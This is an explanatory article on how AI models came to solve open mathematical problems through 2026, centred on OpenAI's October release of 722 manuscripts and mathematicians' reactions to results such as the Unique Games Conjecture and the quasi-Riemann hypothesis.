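# Mathematicians' debate over AI ability after OpenAI's October 2026 proofs

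## What could AI do in mathematics before October 2026?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model it had not released to the public. The manuscripts solve or make progress on 372 open problems. Mathematicians have argued since then over what they show about AI's ability, how far to trust the proofs and whether the way OpenAI published them did harm. Cryptographers had a separate worry, because encryption relies on unproved beliefs about which problems are hard. Over the preceding year, AI systems had gone from finding forgotten answers to settling famous questions.

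### Proofs and how mathematicians accept them

An open problem is a question whose answer nobody knows. Many open problems are conjectures, which are precise statements that mathematicians believe or suspect are true but have not proved. A proof is a chain of reasoning, without gaps, that leads from accepted starting points to the statement and covers every case. For example, a proof that two odd numbers always add up to an even one starts by writing them as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even because it is twice a whole number.

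Checking examples cannot prove that a claim holds for all numbers. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number (one divisible only by 1 and itself) for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A single counterexample like this is enough to disprove a claim about all numbers. Several of the best-known AI results before October 2026 were counterexamples, in which the model found an object that people had thought could not exist.

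A mathematician with a new proof usually posts it online as a preprint, a paper that no journal has reviewed, and specialists check it for gaps. A journal then asks expert referees to check the argument and judge its worth, which takes half a year or more for a typical proof, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, adds two slower stages, so in his view a correct proof that nobody understands is less than halfway through the process. Other mathematicians have to digest the result and use it in their own work, and eventually someone has to restate it in textbook form.

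### Lean

Correctness, at least, is something a computer can help with. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and a formalization is a statement and its proof rewritten in such a language. The fact about odd numbers looks like this:

```
theorem odd_plus_odd (a b : Nat) :
    (2*a + 1) + (2*b + 1) = 2*(a + b + 1) := by omega
```

The first line names the theorem and declares that a and b are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The second line contains the claim. The proof follows the sign ":=" and uses "omega", a built-in routine for simple whole-number arithmetic. The routine works out the detailed steps, and a small core program checks them. Lean would reject the file if the final 1 were a 2.

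A person still has to judge whether the statement in the file is the intended one. In this example, a reader must see that 2a + 1 covers every odd number. For a research result, the definitions may run to hundreds of lines, and a mistake in one of them can result in a valid proof of the wrong statement. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes this check as the crucial piece of verification left to humans. A formalization may also assume earlier theorems without proving them, so a careful reader also checks what it assumes.

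### P, NP and NP-hardness

Several of these results concern how hard a problem is for any computer. Computer scientists measure a method by its running time, the number of steps it needs as the input grows. Comparing each of n items with every other takes about n² steps, while trying every possible selection of the items takes about 2ⁿ steps.

| Items (n) | n² steps | 2ⁿ steps | Time for 2ⁿ at a billion steps a second |
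|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Growth like 2ⁿ is exponential. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. If the list is 3, 9, 14, 22, 31 and 40 and the total is 57, anyone shown 3, 14 and 40 can confirm the answer by adding them. Finding those numbers by brute force means trying up to 64 selections, and a list of sixty numbers has more than 10¹⁸.

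A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them. The adding-up puzzle is NP-hard. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for such problems, which amounts to saying that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. A paper that proves a problem is NP-hard therefore shows that the problem has no fast method if this belief is correct.

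### From search engine to test candidate

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* calls this the tipping point, though Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. An embarrassment in October 2025 showed that this success did not extend to research.

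The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems, some trivial and some deep. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that lists them as open or solved. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that the model GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder reported that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes Bloom's reply, which called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had found papers in which people had already solved the problems. Weil deleted the post. Finding those papers was useful, but it was a literature search and not new mathematics. The episode taught mathematicians to ask whether the solution in any later claim had already been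 published.

Others made the same mistake. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what looked like the first solution to an Erdős problem produced entirely by AI, but within hours another user found that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. Ten days later Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had an AI solution to a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier one. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, which tells this story, also gives some rare figures for how often such attempts succeed. In January a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems marked open, solved four and found old solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team reported solving 9 out of 353, at a few hundred dollars each.

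*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) was designed to test how well AI models could solve problems whose answers they could not have read. It used ten questions that its eleven authors had answered in their own research, but they had never posted the answers anywhere. They published the questions in early February 2026 with the answers encrypted, and unlocked the answers about a week later. Each human proof was roughly five pages or less, and most of the questions were lemmas, small steps toward a larger theorem. The test did not cover choosing good questions or inventing new theories, which the authors regard as most of what matters in research.

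The public models did poorly. In the organisers' own trials they produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A near-identical proof of one of those two already existed. OpenAI tried an unreleased model and at first thought that six of its ten attempts were probably right. After experts found an error, the company put the number at five or more in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Its staff had suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising, asked it for clearer versions after expert feedback, and sometimes picked the best of several attempts. The result is impressive, but this help makes it a poor measure of what the model could do on its own.

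The organisers ran the whole second round themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten new problems with human proofs of up to eight pages and tested four systems on them over a few days around the end of May. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three, from university teams, were "harnesses", programs that call public models repeatedly and have them check and correct one another's answers. Thirty experts refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written which. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor repairs, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

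*Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the best single system, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six problems. Scientific American counted six or seven, because some answers were borderline, and four or five for ChatGPT on its own. ChatGPT's run cost $117 in all, and the ETH–Aarhus run cost about $3,200, including $951 for a geometry problem on which no system made real progress.

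The referees' reports are more informative than the totals. One system solved a problem about random processes using a different approach from the problem's human authors, who had needed four to five weeks. Systems did best when a similar result had already been published. Three solved one problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had also contributed the problem, and some copied the proof's notation, including its letter labels, without credit. The systems also tended to explain the routine steps in detail and rush through the hard one, which made errors especially hard to find.

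The June scores understate what AI could do at the time, because the rules allowed only publicly available models and an unreleased model had already gone much further.

### The unit distance problem

Among n points on a flat sheet, some pairs may be exactly 1 apart. Erdős asked in 1946 how the maximum number of such pairs grows with n. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four pairs, and squashing the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five.

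Erdős's own best arrangement starts from a square grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point deep inside the grid has sixteen others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes those distances 1. Choosing numbers with more such representations as n grows gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs at distance 1, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent tends to zero, so the total grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, was much higher, at around n^(4/3).

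On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, there are arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. The company had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems.

Points of the square grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős in effect stayed inside this one number system and brought in more and more primes. The model instead kept the set of primes fixed and moved through an endless sequence of richer number systems. Each of these forms a lattice, a regular grid in a space of many dimensions, and projecting a bounded piece of it onto the plane gives the arrangement of points. Other quantities could grow along with the number system and outweigh the gain. A theorem of Golod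 and Shafarevich, which number theorists know well but most people who worked on the problem did not, supplies a sequence in which those quantities stay under control.

OpenAI asked outside specialists to check the argument. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who knew the number theory involved, was soon convinced. Nine mathematicians then rewrote the proof in a few pages and published it, with a personal comment from each, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They found the original valid but more complicated than necessary. Will Sawin saw that a single prime was enough where the model had used many. Their simplified version yields a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and Sawin later raised the figure to 0.014. The gain is still small in practice, since n^0.014 is only about 25 when n is 10¹⁰⁰, but the conjecture ruled out any fixed δ.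 Victor Wang, another of the nine, remarked that checking went smoothly because the argument, once digested, was short, and that people might have been less willing to spend time on a longer one.

A computer check followed within weeks. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line Lean version of the proof that assumes two older theorems without proving them, one from the work of Golod and Shafarevich. Its authors compared both statements with the original sources by hand.

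Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. He was nonetheless relieved that the result was a disproof, because a counterexample might come from trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof would probably have needed a major new idea. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the same group of experts would have found a counterexample in similar time if anyone had assembled them to look for one. But nobody had a reason to do so, because nearly everyone believed Erdős. Wood also warned that looking at one success leaves out the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. I find her first point the most persuasive reading of the May result. On that reading, the model had an advantage because of its breadth and because it worked on the unpopular side of a question.

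### Ten results in August, one in September

The next announcement, on 1 August, covered ten problems. The results came from an internal version of Astra, then OpenAI's next major model, and ranged from sphere packing to quantum computing, including a hardness result about lattices that bears on cryptography. One of the problems concerns sets of points in which every pair is joined by a line and each line has one of k colours, with no triangle of a single colour. With two colours, such a set can have at most five points. The model proved that as k increases, the maximum number of points grows faster than any exponential, which settled another Erdős problem.

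OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalized each argument in Lean. The $2,000 excludes the cost of building the model and of attempting the problems it failed to solve. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success.

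Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable model without internet access and had five solutions within a day. This weakens the case that Astra was far ahead of its rivals. It also suggests that models already in use could solve more open problems than anyone had asked them to, although Alpöge had the advantage of knowing which problems were within reach.

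Henry Yuen, whose 2016 theorem was the starting point for one of the ten proofs, thought checking the calculations might take an afternoon. Yuen wrote that there would still be no explanation of why anyone would have thought of the approach.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute posed in 2000, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The prize for solving it is a million dollars. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that a flow can break down this way when the fluid starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force. The official problem allows such a force, so the proof counts as a solution.

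OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes an effort very different from the cheap runs of August. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at the same time, all copies of a model that can run code and exchange messages. They produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and the Lean version took 17 hours more. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. Staff steered the work by moving agents over from other problems, giving them a solution the system had just found for a related equation, and passing useful ideas between groups. Quanta Magazine reported that the agents also relied heavily on a strategy Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. A dispute over credit with Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University broke out immediately.

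### What mathematicians expected next

Few of the mathematicians closest to these results expected progress to stop. Gowers had bet in May that AI would not plateau and would soon solve many problems that nobody could later dismiss as easier than they looked. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved dozens of Erdős problems, gave up working on them because there was "no point anymore". Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine who had checked the unit distance proof, received the Fields Medal in July and announced the same day that he was moving to OpenAI. OpenAI reported in September that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was still in training and improving.

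Opinions differed more on what this would do to the subject. Litt thought it unlikely, but feared that mathematicians would play "the slot machine for theorems", stop training young people and let the discipline die of indifference. Tao, writing in August, declined to forecast what AI would be able to do and asked what would follow if it could handle a reasonable share of research problems. His answer was that mathematics would move from proof scarcity to "proof abundance". Journals, prizes and careers all rest on the assumption that proofs are rare. Tao argued that if proofs became plentiful, they would pile up waiting first to be verified, then to be written up readably, and finally to be read by volunteer referees.

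## What did OpenAI publish on 6 October 2026?

At 6 p.m. Eastern time on 6 October, OpenAI opened a public repository of mathematics on GitHub, a website where programmers store files and track every change. It held the 722 manuscripts, Lean proofs for many of them and some notes on how the model had worked. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is about a page long and names no results. Most of the detail comes from the files and from people who went through them over the next few days.

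### The repository

A catalogue lists the results, and each manuscript has its own folder, named by title and date. Separate folders hold the Lean files and the summaries of the model's reasoning. Several manuscript folders are dated between 18 September and 6 October, so OpenAI seems to have finished at least some of the manuscripts in the four weeks after its Navier–Stokes announcement.

OpenAI included protocols for revising and citing the manuscripts. A file on GitHub can change at any time, so anyone who relies on a theorem needs to know which version they read and whether the theorem still stands. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A public change log records that the error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the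 other two needed.

Mathematicians do not usually look for new papers on GitHub, and OpenAI said it was still exploring hosts that the research community runs. It also said it had drawn on recommendations from an independent advisory group of mathematicians, though it did not follow all of them.

Every manuscript names its author as "OpenAI", so a reader with a question about a proof has no individual author to write to. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, calls this attribution highly unusual in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He also thinks the company meant to keep its mathematicians anonymous.

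In the README, the repository's introductory page, OpenAI warns that the manuscripts are at different stages of verification, that not all have Lean versions, and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index to part of the release, quotes this warning.

### What the manuscripts cover

OpenAI counts its results in families. A result family is one problem, or a group of linked problems, with one or more manuscripts about it. The 372 families average about two manuscripts each. Family 102, for example, concerns the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. One manuscript proves the conjecture, and at least three more prove, without relying on the conjecture, that particular approximation problems are NP-hard.

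The index covers just over a quarter of the release as it stood on 7 October, mainly the parts closest to computer science.

| Field | Families | Manuscripts | One of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical computer science | 40 | 73 | A faster method for finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total |
| Combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements | 37 | 50 | Five colours are too few for the plane if points exactly 1 apart must differ |
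| A selection from logic, quantum computing, probability and other fields | 26 | 65 | How quickly a particular card shuffle mixes the deck |

The first result in the table concerns the NP-hard adding-up puzzle described above. For n numbers, a textbook method that splits the list in half takes about 2^(0.5n) steps, and the new manuscript lowers this to 2^(0.49n). For sixty numbers, that means roughly 700 million steps instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors. The result is of interest because it gets the exponent below 0.5n at all, but the saving makes no practical difference and the problem remains exponentially hard.

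The colouring result, like the unit distance problem, deals with points exactly 1 apart. Mathematicians already knew that seven colours are enough, so the answer is now six or seven. Another family contains new bounds for the unit distance problem itself. Another is about "Snaky", a relative of noughts and crosses in which a player tries to complete a bent shape of six squares.

The other families come from across mathematics, including number theory, algebraic geometry, topology and mathematical physics. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports advances related to three of the five Millennium Prize Problems still open, among them the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. The October release solved none of the five.

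OpenAI presents about 234 of the 372 families (63%) as full solutions and about 100 (27%) as solutions of special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The remaining families contain other kinds of progress. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples like the one in May; most are proofs or disproofs of general statements. *On mass-produced math* also compares the results with a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics and finds 90 of those problems in the release. AI systems drew up the ranking, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the model was not working mainly on obscure questions.

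Some of the manuscripts also depend on others in the collection. A 62-page proof about equations with solutions in fractions relies on two other new results, and four manuscripts cite the one on the Riemann hypothesis. One mistake can therefore invalidate several manuscripts, as the sign error did, which makes the total of 722 less reassuring than it would be if the papers were independent.

### Why the counts differ

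Reports of the release give different totals, mostly because of rounding and confusion between families and manuscripts, and partly because of the withdrawals.

- On 9 October Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), relaying a report by The Verge, had "nearly 400" results. This is 372 rounded up. It also had 719 manuscripts, which is 722 minus the three that OpenAI had withdrawn.
- On 10 October The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, had more than 350 findings, which is 372 rounded down.
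- The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, referred on 9 October to "all 372 of these papers". There are 372 families and about twice as many papers.
- Leech and colleagues on 10 October and Proofs and Prompts on 13 November still gave 722, the number that OpenAI originally posted.

The release as published contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families. The family numbers in the catalogue run to at least 376, so OpenAI must have skipped a few. From 7 October, the count is 719 manuscripts, excluding those withdrawn.

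### How the model produced the results

OpenAI attributes the results to an "internal frontier model", using the industry's term for the most capable current models. In the announcement, the phrase links to the page about Navier–Stokes, which suggests that the same model, or a later version of it, was responsible for both.

The company gave the model about 4,000 problems. According to a Scientific American report summarised in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), almost all the results came from a single agent working from a single prompt (the written instruction that sets a model its task). Dent (2026) writes "most" rather than "almost all" in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In September, by contrast, 10,000 agents worked together. As far as OpenAI has described the process, no human guided the agent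 while it worked on a typical October result.

An agent given a single prompt can still work for a long time, and it may try an approach, abandon it and start again before it delivers a proof. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) asked whether the model had written each proof in one go and then had Lean check it, or whether it had gone back and forth. OpenAI did not specify which in its announcement.

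On average, a result took as much computing power as "roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking". ChatGPT Pro is OpenAI's paid service for demanding questions, and it uses far more computation on an answer than the ordinary version. The figure measures computing power, so the unreleased model may have taken more or less than three hours per result. Some accounts misread it as the time the model worked on each one.

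Leech and colleagues convert the figure very roughly into 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000 per result. The August results fall within this range, at about $2,000 for ten, or $200 each. At those prices, all 372 results would have cost about $37,000 to $372,000, less than the several million dollars OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes alone.

This comparison makes the October method look cheaper than it was, because the average covers only the problems that produced results. The model also worked on thousands of problems without success. If each failure used as much computation as a success, all 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. The upper end is in the same range as the cost of the September effort, but the October attempts produced hundreds of results rather than one.

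Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%. This rate is approximate because a family can contain more than one problem and more than a third of the families are not full solutions.

OpenAI noted in the README that the most famous result, a 199-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the manuscript needed far more than three hours of computing, which is a sensible guess. The release therefore does not show that three hours of ChatGPT Pro are enough for a result of that size.

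### What OpenAI did and did not disclose

OpenAI presented the extra material in the repository as a contribution to "scientific transparency and openness". The company published more than it had to, but the material has large gaps.

| | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | All 722 manuscripts, with Lean versions of some | Lean versions of the rest |
| Prompts | Those for ten results | Those for all other results |
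| Reasoning | Summaries for the same ten results | The model's full reasoning |
| Problems attempted | The total, about 4,000, with some statistics | How OpenAI chose them and which ones failed |
| Computing power | An average and estimates in hours of ChatGPT Pro | The information needed to check the estimates |
| The model | A general description | The model itself, its design and its training |

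A model of this kind writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The full text of those steps would show which ideas it tried and where it went wrong, but OpenAI released summaries instead. The folder containing them is labelled "reasoning traces", which Leech and colleagues consider misleading because each file is a compressed account of the model's attempts. Readers can get some sense of how the model approached the Unique Games Conjecture, which is among the ten families with summaries. For about 97% of the families, they have only the finished manuscript.

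The ten example prompts do not establish that the missing ones contained only the statement of a problem. A prompt can also suggest a method, mention a useful paper or indicate which way the answer is likely to go. In February, OpenAI's staff had encouraged the model to pursue strategies that looked promising.

The day after the release, Marcus complained that the description was too vague to pass peer review and that outsiders knew nothing about the model's design, training or failure rate. The claim about the failure rate goes too far, because OpenAI did disclose the number of attempts. But the objection holds for the individual failures. A list of the problems the model failed to solve would show whether it struggles with particular fields or kinds of argument, which the total of 4,000 cannot show. It would also help to know how OpenAI picked the problems, because a success rate on questions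 that looked within reach means something different from the same rate on a broad sample.

Anyone can still check the theorems despite these gaps, because the manuscripts are all public and a proof's validity does not depend on where it came from. But outsiders cannot repeat the experiment, so they have to take OpenAI's word for how the model found the proofs.

OpenAI promised to add Lean versions as it obtained them, to improve the citations and writing in future releases, and to pay for workshops and conferences for studying the major results. It made no similar promise about the remaining prompts or the list of failures. Leech and colleagues found on 10 October that the prompts and summaries still covered only the original ten results, although OpenAI had by then repaired 14 manuscripts. The model was not available to the public when the manuscripts appeared. OpenAI said it was "working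 to responsibly release" the model but gave no date.

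## What do the most prominent results say?

Many of the 372 problems can't be stated without specialist vocabulary, but several of those that most struck experts can. These come from the theory of computation, the study of prime numbers, and group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Experts had long expected some of the answers, while others settled questions on which they had disagreed.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

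A unique game is a puzzle made of variables and rules. Each variable takes one of k values. Each rule links two variables so that the value of either one determines the value of the other, which is why the games are called unique. The aim is to choose values that satisfy as many rules as possible.

Take three variables, x, y and z, whose values can be 0, 1 or 2. Addition runs in a circle, so 2 + 1 = 0. The rules are:

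- y = x + 1
- z = y + 1
- z = x + 1

If x is 0, the first rule makes y equal to 1 and the second makes z equal to 2, but the third requires z to be 1. Starting with x at 1 or 2 shifts all the values by the same amount, so the conflict remains. No choice satisfies all three rules, but x = 0, y = 1, z = 2 satisfies two, so the best possible score is two thirds.

If the third rule were z = x + 2, every starting value would work. A computer can always recognise a perfectly solvable game quickly, because it can pick one variable, try each of its k values and follow the rules from there. This method becomes unreliable when a few rules have to fail, because nothing shows which rules those are, and following just one of them can make every later value wrong.

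Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that this difficulty is extreme. The theorem in OpenAI's manuscript has two parameters, ε and δ, which can be any numbers between 0 and ½, however small. For each choice there is a number of values k for which it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of game:

- games in which some choice of values satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules
- games in which no choice satisfies more than δ of them.

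With ε and δ both at 0.01, games of the first kind are at least 99% solvable and games of the second kind are at most 1% solvable. Even with a gap this large, no fast method can reliably tell them apart unless P equals NP. If each variable can take k values, random choices satisfy 1/k of the rules on average, so a game that is at most 1% solvable must have a k of at least 100.

The abstract in the *OpenAI Math Collection* describes the proof's polynomial-time method for turning any instance of 3SAT, a standard NP-hard puzzle, into a unique game. Solvable puzzles become games of the first kind and unsolvable puzzles become games of the second. A fast test for telling the two kinds apart would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly, which makes telling them apart NP-hard.

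Researchers had already made partial progress. Windows on Theory's *On the recent proof of the 2-to-2 conjecture* (2018) explains that work by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra made it NP-hard to tell games that are just under half solvable from games that are almost entirely unsolvable. Raising one half to nearly 100% remained open, and experts did not agree that it was possible. When Khot won a major prize for the conjecture, Aaronson wrote in *Subhash Khot’s prizewinning research* that there was "no firm consensus" about whether it was true.

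Rumours of an AI proof reached the field well before the release. On 11 September, friends began texting Minzer, a professor at MIT, to ask about it and suggest that he soon publish anything he had, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Three computer scientists then rushed to release a milestone result.

### What follows for Max-Cut and Vertex Cover

The conjecture matters because of its implications for practical-looking problems such as Max-Cut, where the task is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Max-Cut is itself a unique game with two values, in which each link is a rule that its two ends must have different values. In a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three links.

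Vertex Cover is the problem of finding the smallest set of nodes that includes at least one end of every link. A security firm faces this problem if it wants to place as few guards as possible at the junctions of a building so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. One simple method is to pick a corridor with no guard at either end, put guards at both ends, and repeat until every corridor is covered. No two of the picked corridors share a junction, so any solution needs at least one guard for each of them. The simple method uses two for each, so it never uses more than twice the minimum.

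Finding the exact optimum is NP-hard for both problems, so computer scientists ask how close a fast method can be sure to get.

| Problem | What a fast method can guarantee | NP-hard to guarantee before | NP-hard to guarantee now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | About 87.9% of the maximum | Anything above about 94.1% | Anything above about 87.9% |
| Vertex Cover | At most 2 times the minimum | Anything below about 1.41 times | Anything below 2 times |

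The 87.9% figure comes from an algorithm that Michel Goemans and David Williamson published in the 1990s. Until October, no one had ruled out a fast method that guaranteed 90%. The new result does, unless P equals NP. Under the same condition, no fast method for Vertex Cover can guarantee a solution within even 1.99 times the smallest possible size, so the guards-at-both-ends method is essentially the best there is.

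OpenAI's model proved these two results separately, so they would still hold if the Unique Games proof contained an error. Another separate proof covers Min-UnCut, the reverse of Max-Cut, in which the aim is to leave as few links as possible inside the groups. It shows that guaranteeing an answer within any fixed factor of the best, even a factor of a thousand, is NP-hard.

The conjecture also implies that, for Max-Cut and dozens of other problems, no fast method can offer a better guarantee than semidefinite programming unless P equals NP, as Aaronson explained when Khot won the prize. This technique, which Goemans and Williamson's algorithm uses, solves an easier, continuous version of a problem and then rounds the answer.

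### Moshkovitz's reading of the proof

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture. She read the manuscript on the night of the release and texted her impressions to Aaronson, her husband, who posted them the next day. The manuscript felt to her "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

She complained partly about the writing, which she thought was so bad that nobody could read the paper without AI help. The citations were often irrelevant, and the paper relied on earlier work without explaining why that work could help, even though other results seemed to rule that out. To get a clear statement of what one central component achieves, she asked Astra, which assembled one from claims scattered throughout the paper.

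Moshkovitz was more struck by the mathematics. Proofs in this area usually encode each value as a much longer string, so that checking a few positions can detect cheating. Most build on a few well-known codes. She said this proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", with a recursive construction unlike those used in her field. She still thought there might be a more natural proof based on a different code, and added that "there's a lot for us to learn from the aliens".

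These impressions were formed in one evening, but another assessment supports them. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), an AI-assisted survey of 38 of the result families, provisionally grades the proof's central device as new. The device lets the proof use an existing theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra unchanged, so the strange part of the proof relies on work already well known in the field.

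### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The most celebrated manuscript in the release concerns the Riemann zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, its value is an endless sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, for example, the sum is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler discovered in the eighteenth century that multiplying together one factor for each prime, 1/(1 − 1/pˢ), gives the same value. This works because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so multiplying out the factors produces each term of the sum once (Dunn 2026, *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*). The zeta function therefore carries information about the primes, even though the sum is over all whole numbers.

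Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where a is called the real part. A zero is an input at which the function equals 0. Apart from well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, all zeros have a real part between 0 and 1, a region known as the critical strip. The Riemann hypothesis, which he suggested in 1859, is that these other zeros all lie on the strip's centre line, where the real part is ½.

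Each zero adds a ripple to the count of primes up to x, and the ripple from a zero with real part a grows roughly like xᵃ. Zeros far to the right of the centre line would therefore make the primes much less regular than zeros on it.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis. It requires only that, for some fixed number θ less than 1, no zero has a real part greater than θ, which leaves a strip of constant width along the right-hand edge of the critical strip free of zeros. OpenAI's manuscript proves this with θ = 7/8. Because the zeros in the critical strip are symmetric about its centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip.

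Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region at the edge, which keeps narrowing higher up. They had no proof for any fixed value of θ below 1, not even 0.999999.

According to *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026), the full theorem also covers every Dirichlet L-function and some other relatives of the zeta function. Dirichlet L-functions help count the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …, as the zeta function does for all whole numbers. The theorem implies that there are no Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions extremely close to 1. Number theorists had been working around their possible existence for generations.

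### What it says about counting primes

There are 78,498 primes below a million. The usual estimate, a function called Li(x), adds up each number's chance of being prime, which is about 1 in log t for numbers near t. It gives roughly 78,627, an error of less than 0.2%. The prime number theorem guarantees that the percentage error shrinks to 0 as x grows, and the zeros determine how quickly.

Cook (2026) compares the guarantees in *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis*. In the table below, c is a positive constant, and the last column shows what each formula means in digits.

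| Assumption about the zeros | Possible error, up to a constant factor | Share of the count's leading digits that are right, for very large x |
|---|---|---|
| What was known before October | x · exp(−c (log x)^(3/5) / (log log x)^(1/5)) | Falls towards zero |
| No zeros beyond 7/8 | x^(7/8) · log x | About one eighth |
| The Riemann hypothesis | x^(1/2) · log x | About one half |

If x has 8,000 digits, the 7/8 theorem guarantees roughly the first 1,000 digits of the count, and the Riemann hypothesis would guarantee roughly the first 4,000. The old result didn't guarantee any fixed share of the digits, so it was weaker for large enough x. Leech and colleagues point out that the theorem has little practical value. It removes the need for randomness from some algorithms, but the random versions are already fast.

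### How number theorists reacted

*100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects mathematicians' first responses. It opens with Tim Santens, who had thought of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis as "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the hypothesis a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

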